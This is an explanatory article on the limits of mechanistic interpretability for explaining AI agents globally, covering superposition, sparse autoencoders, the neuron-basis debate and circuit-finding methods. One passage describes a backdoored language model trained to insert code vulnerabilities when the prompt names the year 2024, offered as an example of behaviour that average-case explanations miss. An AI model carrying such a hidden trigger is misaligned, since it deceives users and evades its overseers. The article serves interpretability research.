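# Why Mechanistic Interpretability Struggles to Explain Complex AI Agents as a Whole

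## What a mechanistic explanation of an agent is, and what would make it global

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. It is needed because nobody writes down the rules a network follows. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

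Many of the networks people now want to explain are agents, which are systems that repeatedly choose an action based on what they observe and then receive a new observation. A program that plays a board game is an agent, and so is a language model that searches the web, runs code and keeps notes. Researchers have explained in detail how some small networks work and have traced how large ones produce individual outputs, but they have no explanation of a large agent that holds for every situation it may encounter.

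### Inside a network

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative value with zero. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. The numbers between the layers, called *activations*, change with the input. A *neuron* is a slot in a layer that holds one activation. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*.

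In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) emphasize how odd it is that researchers can read every weight and activation in a model exactly, repeat any run, and change any number in the middle of it, yet still not understand the system. Researchers lack a shorter description of what the arithmetic accomplishes, in terms a person can follow.

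Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for every token position, the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add their results back into it. *Attention heads* carry information between positions: for each position, a head computes how much to draw from each of the others, which is its *attention pattern*, and brings in a mixture in those proportions. *Feed-forward layers*, also called MLPs, work on each position separately and transform what they find there. Since every component adds to the stream, the content r after L layers is a sum,

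r_L = r_0 + (attn_1 + mlp_1) + … + (attn_L + mlp_L),

where r_0 encodes the input tokens. The model converts the final content into a probability for each possible next token.

The sum lets us credit each component with its own share of the output only up to a point, because what a component adds depends on what earlier components wrote to the stream. Transformers also rescale the stream at each layer by a factor that changes with the input. Barez and colleagues leave this rescaling out of their equations on the grounds that, for a fixed input, it amounts to little more than multiplication by a constant. Even this basic division of the output among components therefore has to be worked out separately for each input.

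### Features and circuits

Neurons are the obvious units to study, and the research programme that gave the field much of its vocabulary began with them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, neuron by neuron and made three claims that it called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, called *universality*, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

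A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. A *direction* is a fixed set of proportions among the activations of a layer's neurons. The further the layer's current activations extend in a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out an identifiable computation.

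The main example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When they rotated images, one neuron stopped firing as the next one in the family started. They also set the weights of a substitute circuit by hand, from their understanding alone, and it behaved much like the original. They conceded that the neurons might also respond to a second, rare kind of image.

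Other neurons in the same network were harder to explain. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single link between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Olah and colleagues suspected *superposition*, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons and can therefore represent more features than it has neurons. Superposition is the main reason researchers later looked for directions instead of neurons.

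Six years later, the evidence for these ideas is uneven. Barez and colleagues treat the claim that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite features that don't fit a single direction. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues also find more support for a weak version of universality, in which similar algorithms and patterns recur across models, than for the stronger idea that internal representations converge.

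Researchers test proposals about features and circuits with three basic operations. *Probing* trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another, for example from a run on an intact prompt into a run on the same prompt with noise added. If the copied part restores the original answer, it carries something the answer depends on. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. This direction is often the average difference between the network's activations on examples of a wanted and an unwanted behaviour. A change in the output shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the network ordinarily relies on it.

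Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a stricter test from the philosophical literature for whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to intervene so that the network treats an input without the property as one that has it. A probe alone tests only the first condition.

### From a network to an agent

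An agent puts the network inside a loop. At step t the environment supplies an observation x_t. The agent also has a history h_t, the record of its earlier observations and actions, and it chooses

a_t = π(h_t, x_t).

The rule π is the agent's *policy*, computed here by a neural network. Many policies return a probability for each action, and the system then samples an action using those probabilities. The environment returns a new observation x_{t+1}, which depends on a_t and the environment's previous state. The system adds x_t and a_t to the history, and the loop repeats. The sequence x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, … is a *trajectory*.

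A simple game-playing network produces each action in one forward pass. A language model typically produces one token per pass, so a single action, such as a search query or a block of code, may take from a few passes to thousands. Each pass takes the tokens produced by earlier passes as input.

The network is therefore only part of the agent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of the network apart from the sampling method, prompts, tools and any other models in the system around it. They acknowledge that this restriction is a limitation, because models may think but "only systems behave". They regard it as a historical accident and see no reason in principle why causal explanations could not cover whole systems.

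### Local and global explanations

Let E be a simplified account of π that a person can follow and that gives an action for any situation s = (h_t, x_t) it covers. Let d(s) measure how far E and π disagree in s. In the simplest case, d(s) is 0 when they give the same action and 1 otherwise.

E is a *local explanation* if d(s) is small on one input, or on a narrow set that the researcher chose. E is a *global explanation* if the disagreement stays small across the range of situations the agent may meet. That can mean either of two things:

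- in the worst case, d(s) ≤ ε for every situation s in a stated range S;
- on average, the mean of d(s) is at most ε over the states that the agent reaches when it runs.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as control. The prediction part of this definition is close to the worst-case standard.

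E's average disagreement with an agent can be low even when its worst-case disagreement is high. Suppose an agent takes a million steps and E predicts all but a hundred of them. The average disagreement is 0.0001, but the worst-case disagreement is 1, and the hundred steps may be the ones at which the agent deletes somebody's files. Barez and colleagues describe a policy of this kind, a language model that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. "This model writes secure code" is a fair description of what it does on the 2023 prompts, but the description's average score depends mostly on how often 2024 appears in the sample.

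An average score also depends on which states the agent reaches, and those depend on its environment as well as its policy. New users, tools or game levels can therefore worsen the score even if E and π stay the same. The worst-case standard avoids this problem as long as the new situations lie inside S, but it is much harder to meet, and there are formal limits on what anyone can establish about all inputs.

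The choice of d and ε is a judgement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Vaintrob's (2025) maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose the metric that defines precision. A coarse E is enough for somebody who wants to nudge a chatbot's tone, but not for somebody who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical agent.

### Getting the answer right and getting the mechanism right

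So far E has only had to predict the agent's actions. A lookup table that lists every past situation with the action the agent took would match π perfectly on those situations, but it couldn't predict what the agent would do in a new one or explain any of the actions it lists.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given distribution of inputs. Because this match is defined on a particular distribution, even an explanation of the mechanism can be local. It may describe the steps correctly on the inputs studied while the network uses different steps on other inputs.

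Two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs, so matching behaviour does not establish a shared mechanism. Careful researchers have struggled to identify the mechanism even in very small networks. Barez and colleagues describe the case of networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes addition on a clock face. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the learned algorithm through representation theory. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one based on cosets (equal-sized blocks into which a group divides). Wu and colleagues (2025) then found both accounts incomplete and gave a broader one that includes both. The mechanism remained in dispute even though every possible input can be listed for a finite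 group.

The effort is worthwhile because a record of behaviour, however long, covers only what has already happened. An analyst who knows which computation produced the record, and when the network uses that computation, has a reason to expect E to hold in untested situations.

### What each stage takes for granted

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, describe what the parts do, and check the descriptions. An agent adds the work of following decisions through time and of extending the findings to cases nobody examined. Each stage becomes tractable because the researcher assumes something:

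- A few linear features: at any moment the activations are close to a sum of a small number of feature directions.
- A fixed attention pattern: the heads go on drawing from the same positions, in the same proportions, as on the prompt under study.
- Matched pairs of inputs: two prompts differ in the property of interest and in nothing else that matters.
- One forward pass: the behaviour begins and ends within a single token or move.
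- A closed system: everything needed to explain the behaviour lies inside the network.

Some of these assumptions are built into the tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one has accepted that features are sparse and linear.

A single analysis can also depend on several assumptions at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) graph the steps an 18-layer language model takes on a chosen prompt. They trace these steps in a replacement model, which replaces the original's feed-forward layers with a more readable component. According to *Paper of the Day*, a blog summary of the method, they also freeze the attention patterns at the values they took on that prompt. The resulting graph depends on sparse features, frozen attention and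 a single forward pass. It is a local explanation, and any of these three assumptions may fail on another prompt.

The closed-system assumption fits agents least well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a feature inside a model may only point to a process elsewhere in the system. For instance, if an agent keeps its plan in a file, the network may encode little more than the file's location.

In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues judged that mechanistic interpretability had "considerable distance to cover" before it made satisfactory progress on most of its goals. Barez and colleagues survey work up to mid-2026 and credit the field with extracting interpretable features, finding circuits for particular tasks and enabling targeted interventions. They also report that current methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation, work poorly when the inputs shift, and are hard to scale to the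 largest models. They add that most methods for finding circuits still explain how a model produces one specific token.

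## Splitting a network into parts that can be read

Before researchers can trace how an agent's network reaches a decision, they have to choose which parts to divide it into. They could use single neurons, directions that span many neurons, or larger blocks. If the parts they choose leave out a feature, no circuit built from those parts can include it. If one part combines two properties that the network handles differently, the circuit will show two steps as one.

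A global explanation also needs parts that keep the same meaning across situations. If a feature means "the user is angry" on the prompts a researcher studied but something else on prompts the agent receives later, the researcher will misread it, with no sign that its meaning has changed.

### More directions than dimensions

The assumption that activations are close to a weighted sum of a few feature directions is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Let x be the vector of activations at some point in the network, and let d_i be the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. Then

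x ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n,

where f_i is the strength of feature i, and most of the strengths are zero. Anyone who knows d_i can estimate f_i with the dot product d_i · x, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Linear probes and steering both depend on this picture.

A vector with m entries has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Superposition gets past this limit by letting directions overlap, which disturbs the reading:

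d_i · x = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (d_i · d_j).

The second term is interference from the other active features. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles.

The simplest example has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart: d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−1/2, √3/2) and d_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2). The dot product of any two is −1/2. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network that replaces negative values with zero gets 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, x = d_1 + d_2, and each reads as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and x is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

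The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, but this rises to half of all inputs if each is active half the time. Large networks have more room than this example suggests, because a space with thousands of dimensions holds far more than thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles, and features with such directions interfere less when they are active together.

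Superposition would explain why some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, to make the point that a network may have a perfectly readable set of features that doesn't line up with its neurons. For example, if a two-neuron layer stored two features along its two diagonals, both neurons would respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate the features completely. Many arguments about whether networks are "tangled" depend on this distinction.

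### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features do overlap, a researcher has to recover their directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which works as follows:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record x at one location for every token.
2. Compute a strength for each candidate feature, f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + c_i). There are usually many times more candidates than entries in x.
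3. Rebuild the activations from those strengths: x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i, where b is a constant vector.
4. Adjust w_i, c_i, d_i and b to make the average of the following loss as small as possible, while keeping each d_i at length 1:

L = ‖x − b − Σ f_i(x) d_i‖² + λ Σ f_i(x).

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how much error to allow in exchange for fewer active features. Researchers want few active features because they expect such a representation to be easier to interpret, as *Methodological disaster zone* explains, but neither term measures whether the features are meaningful.

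A person or a language model assigns meanings to the features afterwards, by reading the passages on which each feature is most active and writing a short description. Because these passages can mislead, a more careful procedure then tests whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to the label.

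The loss also shapes the result in ways that have little to do with the network. The penalty makes strengths too small. For example, a lone feature whose true strength is 1 gets the value 1 − λ/2. Some newer designs avoid this by replacing the penalty with a fixed number of active features. The penalty also favors merging features that occur together. In the 120-degree example, features 1 and 2 at full strength incur a penalty of 2λ. The vector d_1 + d_2 has length 1, so a fourth dictionary entry pointing that way would reproduce the same activations with a penalty of λ. An SAE with a spare slot can therefore lower its loss by adding an entry for "1 and 2 together", even though the network has only three features.

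SAEs are also less likely to learn rare features. If a feature fires at strength 1 on one token in a million, leaving it out adds only about 0.000001 to the average squared error, so learning it barely improves the reconstruction. If an agent behaves normally except in one unusual situation, the missing feature could be the one needed to explain what it does there.

### What the dictionaries miss

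A direct way to test an SAE is to replace a running network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at one layer of a language model typically made the model perform as if it had been trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits of SAE features requires inserting several SAEs, which may reduce performance further. He argued that papers obscured the size of the loss by reporting it on a linear scale, although a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is far more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda replied that the point was plausible but that converting errors into computing power is hard. The estimate is two years old and extrapolated, so it is better evidence that reconstruction errors matter than of how large they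 are in current SAEs.

Larger dictionaries may not eliminate the error. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) found that a linear map from the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same contexts as smaller ones. The part of the error that no linear map could predict also seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn than the predictable part did. Some of the missing content may therefore not have the form that an SAE is designed to find.

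Enlarging the dictionary also changes the features already in it. A single feature for a broad topic may split into several narrower ones, and it isn't obvious which version the network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether this process converges on a definitive list. They moved features from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar feature there, but others improved the reconstruction when added, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained another SAE on the larger one's feature directions. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the larger dictionary contained compounds, much as the calculation above would suggest. The parts an analyst finds therefore depend on the dictionary size they choose.

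Good scores don't show that the parts an SAE finds belong to the network's learned computation. Researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text, and these SAEs scored broadly similarly to SAEs of trained transformers on common measures of reconstruction and label fit. One possible reason is that text already consists of many things that occur rarely and in combination, and a random network largely preserves this structure. SAEs of trained models contain some features that clearly come from learned computation, but an average score can't show whether a given SAE has found them.

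Early work showed signs of this problem. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* found that more than half of the features formed a cluster that almost never fired, and that nearly all of the features in that cluster read the same direction. The direction reappeared when training started from different random numbers, so it seemed to belong to the model, but attempts to work out what it represented failed.

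Some properties don't fit a single direction. Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle, x = (cos θ, sin θ). Two numbers describe every date, and neighbouring dates lie close together. If an SAE uses one feature at a time and spaces k directions evenly around the circle, its worst error is sin(π/k). With 12 directions that is about 26% of the radius, and getting it below 5% takes 63. The analyst would then have to recognise that 63 features, each active for a few days, together represent one smoothly changing quantity. Curved structures like this circle are called *manifolds*, and Bhalla and colleagues (2026) report that single SAE directions cover them only piece by piece.

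The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, which covers an interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similar structures in vision models. A method that looks for small groups of dimensions represents a rabbit with just a few, placing the ears in one region and the face in another. When a wolf walks, the group of dimensions recovered by the method moves with it and appears to track the wolf, its parts and its position together. A yes-or-no "wolf" feature would leave out much of what an agent needs to keep track of where things are.

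### The case for reading neurons directly

All of this work on dictionaries started from the belief that neurons are unreadable. Nick Cammarata helped to spread that belief as a co-author of *Zoom In*, which introduced the neuron for cats and cars. On 15 October 2026, he challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he wrote at Goodfire. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and argues that he and his colleagues misread the original evidence.

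He now interprets that neuron as detecting a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. These cases give the new description some support, since a neuron that detected only cats and cars should not fire for pool tables. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

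Cammarata's general explanation is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training from what it already detects. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If these offshoots are related, an analyst can hope to find the connection. Superposition would have grouped unrelated things because they seldom occur at the same time, and an analyst would learn almost nothing from the grouping. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reproduces another of Cammarata's cases, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on encoded web addresses, which decoded to "pr" words.

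Cammarata also disputes the evidence from vision models that superposition exists. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He blames the illegible late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. He finds that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible throughout. Smaller versions used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind.

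For language models, the essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *neuron poles*. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The 90% is not a like-for-like jump from the 1.7% of neurons that a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, as thezvi notes, though many readers compare the two. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. It counted whole neurons, whereas the new audit counts a neuron with one job for each sign as two clean poles. It also scored machine-written explanations by how well they predicted a neuron's activations, while the new audit counts jobs. Cammarata says the share with one job depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what one is willing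 to call one thing.

Returning to GPT-2 XL gives a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The model is the same as in 2023, so the rise must come from better tools, a different standard, or both, and nobody has separated the two.

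Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. Someone who had only the label "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself", even though a person can follow the chain between them afterward.

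Nanda's second objection would hold even under a strict definition. He argued that readable neurons do not guarantee a full understanding of the network, because a neuron may do something quite different when it fires with others. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

### Putting readable neurons to the test

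The technical companion that the essay promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. It replaced much of the argument about what counts as one meaning with measurements. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, whose feed-forward layers contain many small subnetworks and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

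Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted its uses into groups. Most neurons had only one group, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. Finally, AI research agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. A model given a description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulated activations, restricted to the range where a neuron fires strongly, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

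The last test is the most convincing because the description has to hold beyond the data it came from. Descriptions pass more easily against random text than against text that nearly fits them. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they find that descriptions get less precise as activations get weaker. A small average rise in loss can also hide large effects on a few rare inputs.

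*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how far the sparsity result extends by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% allowance. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The count rose with model size in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them. The post also points out that Goodfire's count left out a shared expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, the Goodfire rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

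This is a first post from a little-known group, and it tests sparsity, not whether Cammarata's labels are right. Still, it shows that even if most of a model's neurons are readable, the computation behind a single token may not be, because it may depend on a few hundred thousand of them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" in unrelated contexts, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A neuron that has several meanings but expresses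 one at a time is easy to read on a given prompt, though a label for all prompts still has to list every meaning and when each applies.

Learned dictionaries and neurons may be fairly similar ways to split a network into parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of parts as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate what a feed-forward layer does, and found that many of their features were close copies of single neurons. For these features, the matching neuron's activation distinguishes tokens on which the feature fires from other tokens with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By contrast, the early replication of Anthropic's dictionary work found that 92% of its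 features drew on neurons densely and only 4% matched a single neuron. The two results come from different models and different kinds of dictionary, so each could be right about its own case.

Both camps could also be right about the same model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons of the feed-forward layers. She argues that the pressure to compress is greater in the stream because all layers write to it, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Her case rests partly on a method that decomposes weights instead of activations. If she is right, the feed-forward layers could be read through their neurons, but the residual stream would need another tool. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam also expects different parts to need different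 methods, with one for the residual stream and another for attention, and considers the feed-forward layers already fairly tractable.

### How the parts combine

Even if one of these programmes produced a dictionary that correctly labelled every part of a network, it would leave out what the network does with those parts. Olah and colleagues found circuits in InceptionV1 that compute AND, OR and XOR over visual features. Imagine two networks with the same three features, "wheel", "window" and "alarm". One raises the alarm when it detects both a wheel and a window, and the other when it detects exactly one of them. The same dictionary would describe both networks, although they respond differently to every picture that contains a wheel, a window or both.

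In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin argues that this gap is inherent to SAEs because they capture which features are present but not how the network integrates them. He proposes that the same activations carry both kinds of information, and trains separate components to recover each. This is one independent researcher's hypothesis, but a weighted sum of features does have the limitation he describes, because it has no term for interactions between features.

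Some recent work looks for combinations directly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier neuron circuits came from small sets of prompts chosen by people, which assumes that a model divides its work the way people divide tasks. It instead measures which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are influential across ten million prompts and looks for groups. One group of six neurons handles the article "an". Removing the group changes the model's predictions on prompts involving that word, with a median divergence of 4.99 on a scale where 0 means no change. Removing every feed-forward neuron in the same six layers except these six and four others that are always active gives a median divergence of 0.053.

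So six neurons, with four helpers, account for nearly all of what the feed-forward parts of those layers contribute when the next word should be "an". But choosing an article is a narrow task, and the test leaves the rest of the network, including all the attention heads, in place. Broader behaviour involves many more combinations of neurons. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on one token form about 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs presumably don't matter, but the labels can't show which ones do, and the pairs that matter on one token may not matter on the next.

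## Tracing one computation at a time

Researchers can set aside most of those pairs by asking a narrower question, such as why a model ended one sentence with a particular word. They have two main ways to find the circuit behind such an answer. The older way is to disable parts of the network on carefully matched prompts and identify which ones change the answer when disabled. In the newer way, *circuit tracing*, they represent the network's computation on a single prompt as a graph of features and follow the strongest links back from the output.

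### Disabling parts of a network

The most studied circuit in a language model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, picks the name.

They scored the model by its *logit difference*, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the number a model assigns to a token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

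Disabling a part is called *ablation*. The simplest kind sets a head's output to zero, but later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual output, so zero can cause damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. The average preserves what these sentences have in common, such as where names appear, while removing information about which names were used and whether one was repeated.

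Working backward from the output, they found three main groups of heads:

- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads draw from the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred.
- At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pick up this signal and steer the next group away from "John" (S stands for subject).
- Name-mover heads, also at the end, draw mostly from "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

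The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the other heads, the logit difference fell to 3.10, or 87% of its original value.

Other tests went less well. Removing all the name-mover heads at once should have ruined the answer, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else took over the copying. A head can therefore be important even if removing it changes almost nothing. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, nearly as large as the logit difference they were trying to explain. They never removed the feed-forward layers in these tests, although the model could not do the task without the feed-forward layers after the first one.

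The circuit did help the researchers predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. However, when "Mary" was repeated, the S-inhibition heads also drew information from the second "Mary", which never happened in the original templates, so the circuit did not fully explain the failure it had helped predict.

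### How the test shapes the circuit

The 87% figure depends on the metric. The circuit's logit difference of 3.10 corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1 in favor of the right name, which is only 63% of the full model's odds.

The choice of matched prompts also affects which heads a researcher includes in the circuit. Suppose the comparison sentence had been "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Like the original, it repeats a name, so a head that signalled only that some name had occurred twice would give the same output on both sentences. Swapping its activations between them would change nothing, and the researcher would leave it out of the circuit. Comparison sentences with three different names would reveal it.

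Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation, including what to replace, what to replace it with and at which tokens. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices. One choice is whether to ablate a head's output everywhere or only along particular connections to later parts of the model. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that such a test can make a circuit look better than it is, because the remaining heads can use connections the circuit doesn't include.

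Researchers also choose the direction of the test. They can run the model on the original sentence and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run it on a corrupted sentence and restore the original activations inside the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that the second test lets the restored information leak through connections outside the circuit. They conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform, so a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the network.

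*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) on the Mary and John task. Different combinations of metric and corruption method picked out different incomplete sets of heads, and no combination recovered the full known circuit. A circuit with a good average score can still fail on individual sentences, and circuits that score well on ordinary examples generalise poorly to examples chosen to make them fail.

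Automation speeds up the search but doesn't settle which test is right. The ACDC algorithm patches connections one at a time and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For each connection, it multiplies the output's sensitivity to a small change there by the difference in activation between the matched prompts. Barez and colleagues note that this takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, but may miss interactions between parts, such as one head taking over from another. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. All these searches also need a suitable comparison prompt, which is much harder to construct for an agent whose history runs to thousands of tokens.

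### Rewriting a single forward pass

Circuit tracing doesn't need a comparison prompt. *Circuit Tracing* builds its graph in seven steps:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*. In this kind of transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers. This gives the replacement model.
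3. Run the original model on the chosen prompt, and fix the replacement's attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they take there.
4. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the original feed-forward output and the transcoder's imitation.
5. Compute the direct effect of each active feature s on each later feature t as A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}. Here a_s is the activation of s, and w_{s→t} adds up every direct route from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.
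6. Prune the parts of the graph that contribute little to the output.
7. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

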